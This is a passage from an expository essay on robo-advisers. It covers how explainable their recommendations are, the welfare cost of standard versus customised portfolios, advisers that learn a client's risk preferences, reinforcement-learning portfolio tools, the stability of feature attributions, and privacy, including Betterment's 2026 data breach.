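Other experiments give mixed support to feature-based explanations. Naveed and colleagues describe a study by Deo and others in which users of a replica robo-adviser saw charts, similar to those SHAP produces, of how their answers had affected the result. Deo and colleagues concluded that users benefit from such explanations if they are simple and clearly stated. Schemmer and others showed two focus groups a tool that estimated house prices and used LIME to explain the estimates. Participants expected explanations to be useful but struggled with the idea of feature importance, and some found several explanations at once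 confusing.

Instead of explaining which characteristics its adviser used, a firm could explain how accurate the adviser has been, as the performance label in the lemonade game did. How the firm presents that accuracy may also matter. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) compares algorithmic advice with identical human advice and argues that the difference in influence depends on whether and how people see the adviser's predictive performance.

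### Whether a better explanation would have worked

A defender of the legal duty could reasonably reply that Robex tested a few particular explanations, and that better ones might succeed. Bertrand found the graphics hard to read in places, and her early design was more ambitious than the version the 256 participants used. It would have started from what the user already knew, raised a question to make them curious, and then answered it. It also included the alternative plans and a counterfactual explanation, and she planned to test it on 600 people.

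The test questions also made it hard for the explanations to succeed. Two of the three questions on the recommendation were about what a euro fund is and how much of the client's plan is in one. Telling her that a short horizon lowered her risk score doesn't give her this information, so an explanation could do its job well without improving those scores. This is a weaker defence of the law, though, because the law's stated aim is an informed decision, and a client who doesn't know what she is buying hasn't made one.

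However, Robex's explanations were probably better than many real ones, because the researchers refined them with experts and novices and tried three formats. The adjustable graphic partly worked as a counterfactual explanation, since participants could find out for themselves what would have changed the advice. If interactivity were enough, this group should have done better. The experiment gives no sign of a dramatic improvement, though it had too few participants to rule out a useful one. An adjustable graphic also shows only how the recommendation changes with the client's answers, not whether it was right to begin with, and better design may not fix that. The client with the car could discover that investing less money moves her from plan 5 to plan 4, and still not realise that she belongs in plan 2.

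More recent experiments have not settled the matter, because they did not test interactive or counterfactual explanations. The French field trial used a chart, and Choi and colleagues gave Korean pension savers a paragraph of text. A fair test of the objection would show several hundred people per group how many euros the recommended plan and the plans closest to it would lose in a bad year, and check whether they rejected the bad plans more often.

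The ACPR has kept the duty and added detail. Its *Recommandation 2024-R-02 du 21 novembre 2024 sur le recueil des informations* (2024) advises sellers to define risk profiles and technical terms clearly, and to use scenarios to show that higher returns usually come with higher risk. Such explanations are closer to what novices ask for. It also recommends that online sellers identify contradictory answers, such as a long investment horizon combined with a need for the money soon, and point them out with automatic explanations. These checks can prevent some bad recommendations before the client has to judge them.

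Written reasons can also protect clients who never read them. The aims of the law that Bertrand lists include making distributors more accountable, helping clients understand the advice, and helping them trust it no more than it deserves. Robex's results cast doubt on whether explanations achieve the last two aims, but the experiment did not test accountability. The ACPR reminds sellers that they must keep the client's information and the reasons for the advice throughout the contract and for some time afterwards. An inspector who compared the reasons for plan 5 with the client's questionnaire would see that she needed her money in three years.

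## What a standard portfolio costs compared with a customised one

A firm that sells a few standard portfolios can describe each one clearly, but most clients' ideal mix will fall between two of them. The certainty-equivalent loss is the cost to the client of this mismatch. Lambrecht and colleagues measured it in pounds, but here it is a percentage of the client's savings per year.

### The loss in the simplest model

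Suppose a client divides her money between a share fund and a safe account that pays $r$. Shares earn a premium of $\pi$ a year over the account on average, and their returns have a variance of $\sigma^2$. If she puts a fraction $w$ in shares and has a risk aversion of $\gamma$, the mean-variance rule values her portfolio as highly as a sure return of

$$r + w\pi - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\sigma^2 w^2$$

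The expected return grows in proportion to $w$, but the penalty for risk grows with its square, so beyond some point more shares make her worse off. That point is where the derivative, $\pi - \gamma\sigma^2 w$, equals zero:

$$w^* = \frac{\pi}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

To find the cost of holding some other $w$, subtract its value from the value at $w^*$. Since $\pi = \gamma\sigma^2 w^*$, the difference simplifies to

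$$\text{yearly loss} = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\sigma^2\,(w - w^*)^2$$

Because the error is squared, a client who is twice as far from her ideal loses four times as much.

Suppose the premium is 4% and the volatility (standard deviation) is 16%, slightly lower than in the earlier example. Clara has a risk aversion of 3, so her best portfolio has about 52% in shares. Paul is more cautious, with a risk aversion of 6, so his has about 26%.

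| What the firm does | Distance from the ideal | Yearly loss | Loss on €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the nearest ten points (worst case for someone like Clara) | 5 points | 0.01% | €1 |
| Mistakes Clara for Paul | 26 points | 0.26% | €26 |
| Mistakes Paul for Clara | 26 points | 0.52% | €52 |
| Puts Paul in a 60% portfolio | 34 points | 0.89% | €89 |

Rounding a client to the nearest standard portfolio costs almost nothing. Even with five portfolios spaced 25 points apart, someone like Clara would lose at most 0.06% a year. The French firm's widest gap, between 80% and 100% in shares, costs a client whose ideal is 90% about 0.02%. A firm therefore gains little by offering dozens of portfolios instead of nine.

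Putting a client in the wrong portfolio is much more expensive. Mistaking Paul for Clara costs him slightly more a year than fully automated American services charged in fees. It also cancels the benefit he could get from shares, because holding 52% in shares is as far above his ideal as holding none is below it. In the 60% portfolio he would be worse off than with everything in the safe account.

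The model leaves out jobs, houses, debts, pensions and taxes, and it assumes that Clara and Paul invest for a single period and never panic and sell. Many of these things differ between clients, so including them should make customisation more valuable. But the model also assumes that the firm knows the premium, the variance and each client's risk aversion exactly, which makes customisation look better than it is.

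### Estimates over a whole lifetime

Lifecycle models include more of these facts. They simulate a household's earnings, saving and retirement year by year to find the investment policy that leaves it best off. Researchers usually express the loss from using a simpler rule as the percentage of consumption a household would give up to follow the best policy instead. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the yearly returns above, since households also live on wages and state pensions.

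*Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the most detailed models. It follows American couples with two earners through pay shocks, medical bills, mortgages, taxes and recessions. The model has more than 20 changing quantities, too many for the usual methods, so the researchers trained neural networks to solve it, simulating about half a million lives in each round of training.

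One study compared the best policy with a typical target-date fund, a standard pension fund that moves from shares to bonds as its investors age. The modelled fund holds 90% in shares until age 40, about 50% at 65 and 30% from 71. Compared with the best policy, a household whose retirement savings follow this path loses 1.7% of consumption if it adjusts all its other decisions to compensate, and 2.8% if it adjusts none of them. If it keeps two-thirds in shares at every age, the losses are 1.9% and 2.2%, so this simpler rule does about as well. The target-date fund sells too many shares late in life, when the average household in the model should still have about 60% of its retirement savings in them.

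These figures give every year of life equal weight. Most of the loss comes in old age, so it matters less to a young saver who gives distant years less weight. Measured from age 25, the target-date fund costs 0.45% to 0.59% of consumption. In a revised abstract, Duarte and colleagues put the gain from optimal portfolios higher, at up to 3.5% to 3.7% of average consumption.

Households of the same age can need very different portfolios. Under the model's recommendations, a tenth of households would hold less than 20% of their retirement savings in shares at retirement, and another tenth would hold about 95% or more. Jonathan Parker, one of the researchers, argued in an interview for the Stockholm School of Economics (2026) that target-date funds nevertheless perform well on average. This is consistent with the model, in which the funds roughly match the average household until about age 50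 but suit many households badly.

However, much of the variation does not depend on the client. In the 2023 version, one of the strongest influences is the ratio of dividends to share prices, which helps predict returns in the model. When this ratio is in its lowest quarter, households over 45 should hold less than 40% in shares on average, and when it is in its highest quarter, older households should hold 100%. The ratio is the same for all clients on any given day, so a firm could build it into a standard fund without asking clients for any information. This would be market timing rather than personalisation, and it would benefit clients only if returns are as predictable as the model assumes.

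Among facts about the client, wealth matters most. In a variant where households save less, the wealthiest quarter should hold 23 percentage points more in shares than the poorest quarter at age 36, and 26 points less at 65. In their late forties and early fifties, homeowners with large mortgages relative to the value of their homes should hold 10 to 15 points more in shares than those with small ones. Expected career earnings, health in retirement and temporary changes in pay barely matter. If this is right, a questionnaire could skip several intrusive questions without making the advice much worse.

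The couples in the model are richer and more settled than most savers. They never divorce, and they retire at 65 with about $2 million on average, compared with roughly $600,000 for real households of the same generation. The losses were somewhat larger in the variant where couples saved less, so the estimate depends on who the clients are.

Dahlquist, Setty and Vestman (2017), in *On the Asset Allocation of a Default Pension Fund*, asked how much of the gain a simple rule could capture. They studied Swedes who leave their pension money in a default fund, and used records of about 300,000 people to build a model of savers with realistic differences in income and wealth. Their starting point was the common rule of holding 100 minus your age as the percentage in shares. They then customised the fund in steps:

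| Change to the default fund | Added gain in retirement consumption |
|---|---|
| From "100 minus age" to the best rule based on age alone | 0.3% |
| Adding the pension balance and whether the saver owns shares elsewhere | 0.6% |
| Using everything in the model | 0.6% |

Moving from the standard portfolio to a fully customised one is worth 1.5% on average, and between 0.9% and 2.9% for individual savers. The version published in 2018 reports the same average. The rule with three inputs provides a gain of 0.9%, or 60% of the average gain from full customisation. It lowers the percentage held in shares by 0.8 points for each year of age, 6 points for each 100,000 kronor in the account (about $15,000 in 2007) and 19.6 points for anyone who owns shares outside the pension.

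Suppose two savers are both 50, and one has 300,000 kronor more in her pension and also owns some shares. The rule puts her 38 points below the other saver, 18 because of the balance and about 20 because of the shares, unless one of them reaches the 0% or 100% limit. The pension provider can explain this truthfully in a sentence. The last 0.6% would require a more complicated policy that would be harder to explain.

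Dahlquist and colleagues measured the 1.5% gain over retirement only. They estimate that it would be about 29 times smaller, or about 0.05%, if spread over working life as well, largely because a 25-year-old discounts benefits that are decades away. A firm advertising customised pensions would presumably quote the larger figure, although both describe the same improvement.

### The case for personalising less

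Bianchi and Brière accept that unsuitable portfolios are costly but doubt that firms know their clients well enough to do much better. Their main example is risk aversion. When clients rate their own willingness to take risks from 1 to 10, one person's 6 may be another's 4. Economists prefer hypothetical choices, such as between a safe salary and a higher but uncertain one, but these are also flawed because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

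In a 2010 study, Marinelli and Mazzoli gave 100 potential investors the questionnaires used by three banks. Only 23% got a consistent risk profile from all three. If each questionnaire had assigned people at random to one of three equally common categories, all three would have agreed for about 11%. The 23% figure doesn't show how far apart the other investors' profiles were, and a difference of one category between neighbouring portfolios might cost little. But if the questionnaires often confused investors who need very different portfolios, those errors would cost far more than assigning each investor to the nearest standard portfolio does.

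A firm can use the loss formula to work out when to ignore its own questionnaire. Suppose clients' ideal holdings of shares have a standard deviation of 15 points around the average, and the questionnaire's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 20 points. For clients with a risk aversion of about 4, giving everyone the average portfolio costs 0.12% a year on average. Giving each client the portfolio the questionnaire indicates costs 0.20%, so full personalisation is worse than none. If the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to clients' true ideals, the best policy is to move each client a little over a third of the way from the average portfolio towards the measured one, which costs 0.07%. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 10 points, following the questionnaire fully would cost 0.05%, less than half the cost of the average portfolio.

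Bianchi and Brière's point about sensitivity to estimation errors also applies to returns. If volatility is 16%, even a century of data leaves a standard error of 1.6% (16% divided by the square root of 100), so the premium is uncertain by about 3.2 points, or two standard errors, in either direction. If shares had beaten the safe account by 4% a year over that century, Clara's best holding could plausibly be anything from 10% to 94%. This is a good reason not to tell her she needs exactly 52%, but a weak argument for standard portfolios, because the firm has to estimate the premium for those too.

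Customisation adds a source of error, the client's own figures, which may also change from year to year. Bianchi and Brière consider it an open question how stable people's characteristics are, so some advisers update the client's profile over time.

They also argue that opaque models could most harm people with the least financial skill, because research has found that complex financial products particularly hurt unsophisticated investors. These people might also gain the most from robo-advice, as investors with low incomes and little education seem to. However, the evidence of harm comes from complicated products, such as those that hide their risks behind an attractive headline return. A complicated model can recommend a simple mix of two index funds, which a novice can understand even if she can't follow the calculation. But she might not be able to tell when the calculation had gone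 wrong, as Robex's participants often couldn't with a much simpler model.

In 2009, Blake, Cairns and Dowd compared pension design with aircraft design and argued that investors' security requires some standardisation. The comparison has some force, since a manufacturer can test one design far more thoroughly than a separate design for every passenger. But a firm can use one standard rule that gives investors different portfolios. The Swedish rule works this way, and a regulator could check it once for everybody.

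### Facts that firms can measure

The objections about measurement apply mainly to psychological traits. Account statements, payslips and tax returns record wealth, income and tax rates with little error. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, show how far wealth and income can take an adviser. They extend the formula for the best share to a saver who will go on earning:

$$w = w^*\left(1 + \frac{H}{W}\right)$$

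$W$ is the saver's financial wealth and $H$ is the present value of her future pay and pension. The advice to the young government employee with a safe salary rests on this reasoning, which holds if the saver's pay doesn't move with the stock market. The formula limits the result to between 0% and 100%.

Choi, Liu and Liu give the example of a 55-year-old with $1 million in savings, a risk aversion of 7 and a salary of $100,000 until the end of age 66, followed by a pension of $40,000. Without future income, she should hold 15.5% in shares. They discount her salary at about 10% a year because it is uncertain, and her pension at about 3%, which makes the present value of her future income, $H$, about $925,000. The formula then gives 15.5% × 1.92, or 30%. A full numerical solution gives 33%, while "100 minus age" gives 45%. If she had only $250,000 in savings, with everything else unchanged,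 the formula would give 73%. The adviser could explain to her that the 43-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the change in savings.

They tested the formula on 5,103 combinations of risk aversion, pay, pensions and market conditions:

| Rule | Average loss in lifetime consumption |
|---|---|
| Their formula | 0.06% |
| 100 minus age | 2.00% |
| 60% in shares at every age | 3.75% |
| No shares | 7.86% |
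| 100% in shares | 11.85% |

This is impressive for a formula that fits in a spreadsheet, and it suggests that customised advice doesn't have to come from an opaque model. But the test always used the correct risk aversion, so the 0.06% loss comes from simplifying the calculation and excludes any loss from measuring a client's risk aversion badly. If the 55-year-old's risk aversion were 4 instead of 7, the formula would give her more than 50% in shares instead of 30%.

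To reduce a client's tax, the firm needs to know only her tax rate and what accounts she has, not her psychology. Suppose she pays 40% tax on interest and holds €10,000 in bonds that yield 4%. Moving them to a tax-free account, if she has room in one, saves €160 a year, about three times what Paul loses on the same amount when the firm mistakes him for Clara.

Firms may not even have these facts. Bianchi and Brière found that robo-advisers rarely considered savings held elsewhere, although a few were starting to. Wealthfront, for example, had linked its service to tax software and to other platforms where clients invested or borrowed.

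Future pay is also harder to measure than current pay. *Practical Finance* relies on the finding that the average American household's pay is almost unrelated to share returns. But lower earners' pay moves more closely with the stock market, and their best retirement portfolios can differ greatly from a target-date fund, according to Scott, Shoven and colleagues (2026) in *Life Cycle Portfolio Choice with Human Capital and Social Security*. *Life-Cycle Welfare Losses from Rules-of-Thumb Asset Allocation* estimates that the usual age-based rules cost workers almost nothing if they face no risk of long-term unemployment, but 3% to 9% of annual consumption if a long spell without work can permanently reduce their earnings. In that case, the rules have young people take too much risk.

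When pay moves with the market, Choi, Liu and Liu subtract $\beta H/W$ from the recommended share, where $\beta$ measures how strongly lasting changes in pay follow share returns. Suppose the 55-year-old with $250,000 works in a business where a 10% rise or fall in the market raises or lowers her long-term pay by about 2%, so that $\beta$ is 0.2. Her recommended share then falls from 73% to zero. Her payslip doesn't show this link, so the adviser would have to ask what happens to her job when markets crash.

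## Advisers that learn a client's preferences over time

Even if the 55-year-old answers that question accurately, her job and her feelings about risk may change. Most robo-advisers treat a client's risk aversion as constant and recalculate her portfolio only when she updates her profile. Researchers have designed advisers that keep learning about their clients. Those clients would need to know why their portfolio has changed, as well as why it was first recommended. Feng and colleagues point out that users struggle to tell whether new advice reflects real information about the market or an arbitrary adjustment to the model.

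### How often to ask about risk

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models an adviser that manages a client's money month by month and asks about her risk aversion at regular intervals. Her true risk aversion is the product of three factors. The first rises with age. The second reflects her circumstances and jumps at random when, say, her income changes or she learns more about investing. The third depends on the economy and is higher in recessions. The adviser can track her age and the economy on its own but has to ask about her circumstances.

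Her answer also depends on her mood:

$$\text{stated risk aversion} = \text{true risk aversion} \times e^{-\beta z}$$

Here $z$ is how much better shares have done than expected since the last contact, averaged per month, and $\beta$ measures how strongly $z$ affects the risk aversion the client reports. Suppose $\beta$ is 4 and the adviser asks every three months. The client reports a risk aversion 31% above her true one if shares do 20 percentage points worse than expected over those months, and 23% below it if they do 20 points better.

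With a longer gap between contacts, good and bad months cancel out, but the client's circumstances are more likely to change without the adviser knowing. In the paper's numerical example, her circumstances have a 5% chance of changing each month, and a typical change raises her risk aversion by about half or cuts it by more than half. Capponi and colleagues judge each interval by the average error in the adviser's estimate of her risk tolerance, which is roughly the percentage error in her holding of shares. The errors below come from their approximate formula. The losses come from the formula in the previous section, assuming that the client's ideal holding is 60% in shares and the premium is 4%.

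| Time between contacts | Average error | Yearly loss on €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | €7 |
| 4 months | 12% | €6 |
| 12 months | 18% | €19 |

Four months is the best interval on Capponi and colleagues' measure. Monthly and yearly contact look equally bad on it, but yearly contact causes nearly three times the loss. This is because moods cause many small errors, while a missed change of circumstances causes a rare large one, and the loss grows with the square of the error. A firm that is unsure how often to ask should probably ask more often. The best interval is longer for clients who are easily swayed and shorter for those whose circumstances change often. The $\beta$ of 4 is only illustrative, since the researchers sketch how a firm could estimate it from brokerage records but do not estimate it themselves.

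Wealthfront already had a crude version of this policy. It allowed one change of risk score a month, and encouraged people who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another manager. A firm could also avoid some of the trade-off by asking about a client's circumstances separately from her feelings. A monthly question about whether her job, income or family has changed would pick up little of her fear of the market.

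The portfolio also takes her future moods into account. The best share to hold in stocks is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\mathrm{E}[ZG]}{\mathrm{Var}[ZG]}\;-\;R\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[ZG,\,G]}{\mathrm{Var}[ZG]}$$

$Z$ is next month's return on shares above the safe account, $R$ is one plus the safe interest rate, and $G$ is what a euro invested after that month will have grown to by the end date. The first term is the myopic part and the second is the hedging part. If $G$ were always 1, the first term would be the ordinary mean-variance answer and the second would be zero. The hedging part usually lowers the holding of shares, because the client will want fewer shares after a fall, and so earn less later, and will want more after a rise. This month's result therefore has a lasting effect on her wealth, which makes shares riskier for her than for someone whose risk tolerance stays the same.

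A firm could tell an ordinary client, "We hold slightly less in shares than your answers suggest, because you are likely to want to sell after prices fall." She can understand this, but she can't check it if the firm used other investors' behaviour to estimate how nervous she would be.

### When a frightened client asks for less risk

Clara, from the previous section, has a risk aversion of 3 and holds 52% of her €10,000 in shares. Over the next three months, shares return 20 percentage points less than expected. Her answers now imply a risk aversion of 3.9, for which the best holding is 40% in shares. The adviser has to decide whether to sell some of her shares.

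If only her mood has changed, obeying her costs her about €6 a year. If her circumstances have changed, perhaps because she has lost her job, refusing costs her slightly more. On these figures, the adviser has no good reason to resist a change of this size. It would have a better reason to resist selling everything, which would cost her about €104 a year if her true risk aversion were still 3.

Capponi and colleagues have a stronger argument for resisting, which is that shares pay more in recessions. In their simulations, shares return an average of 8.1% a year in normal times and 13.7% in recessions, with only slightly more volatility. They compare three clients who all hold 60% in shares in normal times:

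| Holding in recessions | Average yearly return over ten years | Yearly return that 95% of simulations beat |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| 78% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

If their recession figures are right, Clara's move from 52% to 40% would cost her about €117 over a year of recession instead of €6. The case for resisting the move therefore depends almost entirely on a forecast. The simulation also assumes that the adviser can detect a recession as soon as it begins, and it leaves out the crash that often comes with one. Capponi and colleagues accept that recessions are hard to detect in practice, and suggest that the adviser encourage clients to keep a constant mix instead of buying more.

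This advice is probably sensible for someone who won't need the money for twenty years, but it does more than correct Clara's mistakes. In the model, only her reaction to recent returns is a bias, while her greater caution in recessions is part of her true risk aversion. An adviser that keeps her at 52% to raise her expected wealth is therefore overriding what she really wants, and Capponi and colleagues describe this as going against the client's wishes. This is paternalism if she can't overrule the adviser, and if the firm also tells her that the portfolio matches her risk profile, it is misleading her.

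The firm also has an interest in the outcome, because it charges a percentage of the money she keeps with it. She should know before signing that the adviser may argue against selling after a fall, and how to insist. When she asks to sell, the adviser might resist but leave the decision to her, with a message like this: "You want to go from 52% to 40% in shares. Another 30% fall in shares would cost you about €1,560 if you stay and €1,200 if you switch. Shares have often done well after recessions, but they may not this time. Has your job or your need for the money changed? If you still want to switch, confirm and we will do it today."

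### Learning from the portfolios a client chooses

Questionnaires measure risk aversion badly, so an adviser could watch what the client buys instead. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) propose a way to do this in *Robo-advising: Learning Investors' Risk Preferences via Portfolio Choices*. Each month their algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It identifies whether the market currently has low, medium or high volatility.
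2. If the client has chosen fewer than a set number of portfolios in that kind of market, five in the main simulation, it asks her to choose one. It works out which risk aversion would make her choice the best one, and averages this with her earlier results.
3. If she has already made five choices, it invests for her according to the average.

Suppose that in medium-volatility markets a client chooses 30%, 35%, 42%, 53% and 70% in shares. With the paper's figures for returns, these choices imply risk aversions of about 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6. The average is 10, so from then on the adviser puts 42% of her portfolio in shares in such markets.

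Alsabah and colleagues prove that this works eventually. With high probability, the client does almost as well as she would with an adviser that knew her risk aversion from the start, in all but a limited number of months. That number grows with the precision required and with how many choices the adviser needs to see. The number of choices that guarantees the right estimate in one kind of market is at most

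$$1 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta\,\xi^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the client's mistakes, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $\xi$ is the gap between the levels of risk aversion that the adviser tries to tell apart. For the simulated clients, who make large mistakes, this upper limit is more than 20,000 choices for 95% certainty. Alsabah and colleagues note that such limits are very conservative. A rough calculation suggests that about 5,000 choices would be enough, but at one a month even that would take about 400 years.

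The adviser can recommend a portfolio close to the best one without estimating the client's preferences exactly. In the simulations, five choices in each kind of market brought clients close to the best possible result within two years. After five choices, the share holding would typically be off by six or seven percentage points, which costs about 0.04% a year.

The adviser stops asking because each choice takes up the client's time. Alsabah and colleagues assume that a choice takes her an hour, worth $29.51 at the median American household income, or 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. Fifteen choices would take about $440 worth of her time. An investor who managed her own money would spend $354 worth of time every year, which accounts for much of the algorithm's advantage. The algorithm still did better when her time was given no value, because it averaged out her mistakes. A client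 who picks a portfolio in thirty seconds would spend far less time, but her choices might also reveal less about her preferences.

The algorithm relies on clients being right on average, but real choices may reflect the website more than the client's preferences. Gamba and colleagues cite a study in which investors who had previously held only shares stayed at a platform's default of 50%. An adviser that learned from those choices would learn the default instead of the investors' preferences. The algorithm also estimates a separate risk aversion for each kind of market, so if fear led Clara to always choose 40% in volatile markets, it would treat that as her preference and give her 40%.

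An adviser that learns from a client's past choices can easily explain its recommendation: "In markets like this one you have chosen between 30% and 70% in shares, so we have picked 42%." The client can check this against her own record, and it is a fair summary of the calculation, but it doesn't tell her whether 42% suits her purpose. If she needs €6,000 for a car in three years, the adviser could learn from her choices that she likes shares without ever learning about the car.

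### Six mandates and a goal in plain language

Pishehvar (2026), in *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application*, starts from the purpose. The user types a goal, such as buying a house in three years, and the software assigns it to one of six mandates. Simple keyword rules handle common goals and a language model handles the rest. Four "experts" then serve the mandates. Each expert is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the highest reward. Pishehvar (2026), in *A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management*, gives the reward for each mandate:

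| Mandate | What the training mainly rewards | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark | Return above an equal split between the same shares | Momentum |
| Gain in 30 days | Recent average return | Momentum |
| Gain in a year | Return relative to risk | Growth |
| Preserve capital | Staying close to the portfolio's highest value | Defensive |
| Harvest tax losses | Using losses on shares held for under a year | Tax-aware |
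| Long-term gains only | Not selling within a year of buying | Tax-aware |

Six categories are few for a system this complex. The software puts both saving for a ten-year-old's education and "aggressive growth" under "long-term gains only", although it records a different level of risk for each. In one of Pishehvar's examples, a user wants steady growth but must sell some shares next month for a down payment, and no single category covers both aims.

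But the user can check a mandate, unlike the networks' millions of parameters. The system could ask her, "You want to buy a house in three years, so we will try to protect your savings rather than make them grow. Is that right?" Participants in Naveed and colleagues' focus groups wanted this kind of confirmation that the system had understood them. Pishehvar's software also shows each proposed trade with its reason and tax effect, and sends nothing to the broker until the user approves. Some of these reasons are excellent, such as that waiting 26 days before selling 50 Apple shares would save the user $257 in tax. The software should also tell her that a fall of about 3% in the share price would wipe out the saving.

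A client can confirm the mandate and still get a portfolio that does not serve it. The system can hold only shares and cash, and its training penalises holding more than 5% in cash, even under "preserve capital". The defensive expert's largest holding was Alphabet, Google's parent company. An honest sentence for the house buyer would therefore have to add that most of her money may be in the shares of a few large companies and that she could lose a third of it before she buys, which would give her good reason to decline.

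The system can also depart from the user's stated goal. It infers an objective from her past trades. If its confidence is above 70% and she reviews and approves the inferred profile, that objective replaces her own. The software that combines the experts can also shift towards a different expert when the market changes. In either case, "because you are buying a house" would no longer fully explain the advice.

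The tests so far provide little evidence about whether the advice is good. Pishehvar tested four versions of the system on ten large American shares over 14 trading days in June 2026, with no trading costs. The four versions lost between 4.7% and 5.1%, while an equal split between the ten shares lost 8.0% and a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 2.8%. For the version that also used news, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over the equal split ran from −2.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The advantage almost disappeared over 30 days, and over 60 and 90 days every version tested did worse than the equal split. Pishehvar notes that nobody has yet used the system with real money.

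### Whether feature attributions can fill the gap

The mandate doesn't explain why the defensive expert prefers one company to another, but post-hoc methods might. In *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, de-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to a similar system's decisions at the moment it traded. They could list the inputs behind each decision and found that the important ones changed with market conditions. In the 2024 preprint, they left tests with real investors to future work.

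Such tests might go badly, because the inputs are mostly market data. When *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applied SHAP to another such system, the main drivers were the Treasury bill spread and recent volatility. Few savers could use an explanation such as "We sold some of your shares because the Treasury bill spread changed."

An input can determine the portfolio without improving it. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) studied two models that traded shares daily in tests covering 2006 to 2024. Some signals had little influence on the holdings but caused so much trading that their costs outweighed their benefits. When Liang and colleagues estimated each signal's yearly contribution to return relative to risk, only about 10% of the estimates were statistically significant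 at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Even so, they used these attributions to give less weight to signals that had persistently hurt performance, which halved one model's trading and raised its return relative to risk, after costs, by over 40%. Firms therefore have a good reason to calculate attributions, even if they never show them to clients.

Attributions to the client's own characteristics would mean more to her, but they can be unstable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and applicant. The first run gave loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons for refusal. The second gave savings, current account status and credit history. SHAP estimates what the model would do without a piece of information by replacing it with values from a sample of other people,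 and a different sample can change the ranking.

Retraining the model can change the ranking too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can cover every input, remain stable under retraining and be faithful to the model. If income and debt carry much the same information, one model will rely more on income and another, equally good, will rely more on debt, so any fixed ranking misdescribes one of them. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This could give a saver a better explanation, such as "Your age and the years until you need the money mattered about equally", which is less precise than a ranking but more likely to remain true.

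Firms could avoid some of these problems. A robo-adviser that asks eight questions could calculate the attributions exactly against a fixed comparison group, which would remove the differences between runs. The advisers that learn from answers or past choices don't need SHAP, because the firm can rerun the calculation without the recent market fall, or show the client the choices it averaged. Pishehvar's system takes less than a second to produce a recommendation for ten shares, so it could run the house buyer's portfolio under all six mandates and show her how each would change her holdings. She could then see whether "preserve capital" leads to a safer portfolio than "gain in a year", though not why the system favours Alphabet over Exxon.

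## Protecting privacy: fuller client profiles and portfolios computed on encrypted data

Pishehvar's software infers a user's objective from her past trades, and some advisers also read her bank transactions. In 2017 Wealthfront launched Path, a tool that connected to clients' accounts at other firms and used their real transactions to calculate how much they saved and spent, according to Fortune's *Wealthfront Puts More ‘Robo’ Into Financial Planning* (2017). Wealthfront tells clients that the more bank, brokerage, mortgage and credit card accounts they link, the better its advice will be. Linking accounts saves a client from having to estimate her spending, but it reveals far more about her than the total she spends.

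### What an account link reveals

To link an account, a Wealthfront client picks her bank from a list and enters her username and password for it. Wealthfront's *Why do I have to update my account links?* explains that the company moved the work of connecting accounts to Plaid, a specialist company that supplies balances and transactions. The data Plaid collects depends on which of its products the app uses. Visa also links accounts, and its privacy notice lists the amount, time, location and merchant of each payment, sometimes the individual items bought, as well as loans, mortgages, pensions, credit limits and standing orders.

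Suppose Clara's adviser wants to know what share of her pay she saves. The answer is a single number, but the 1,000 payments she makes in a year may also show that she paid a clinic and a divorce lawyer and donated to a mosque. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (Blumenstock and Kohli, 2023) gives a similar example with location data, where a visit to an obstetrician and then to a maternity shop reveals more than either visit alone. Card payments to the same two places would reveal as much.

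The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts firms to personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for their stated purpose. This principle, data minimisation, limits which facts a firm collects and how detailed they are. For example, the linking company could calculate Clara's savings rate, pass on that one figure and delete the payment records.

Whether an adviser needs a fact depends on how it uses it. The two German services asked for eight facts but used only one to set the share of equities. They might have needed the other seven to check suitability, but not to choose the portfolio. The Swedish pension rule captured most of the gain from customisation with only three facts. A firm whose advice depends on forty facts has a better case for collecting them. Data minimisation therefore allows personalisation, but it should stop firms from collecting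 data for personalisation that never happens. It restrains a firm less if the firm defines its purpose as planning the client's whole financial life. The UK's targeted support avoids much of this problem, because a firm needs only limited information to place someone in a group.

### The Betterment breach

Data that a firm holds can also be stolen. On 9 January 2026 an attacker phoned a Betterment employee, using a false caller ID that read "Betterment IT", and obtained login details and a one-time passcode. According to Betterment's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used these to register a new device and open several marketing and operations applications. About four hours later, some 460,000 customers received a message that appeared to come from Betterment and promised high returns to people who sent money to a cryptocurrency wallet. Betterment cut off the attacker 32 minutes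 later and subsequently compensated customers for their losses.

The attacker also took data on about 1.4 million customers and business contacts. For most, this was only a name, or a name and an email address. *Betterment Data Breach*, an entry on the leak-tracking website Have I Been Pwned, reports that some records also included dates of birth, phone numbers and home addresses. A criminal group demanded payment, Betterment decided not to engage, and the group posted the data online on 23 January. The attacker never reached customers' accounts, because those systems accept only devices that Betterment manages.

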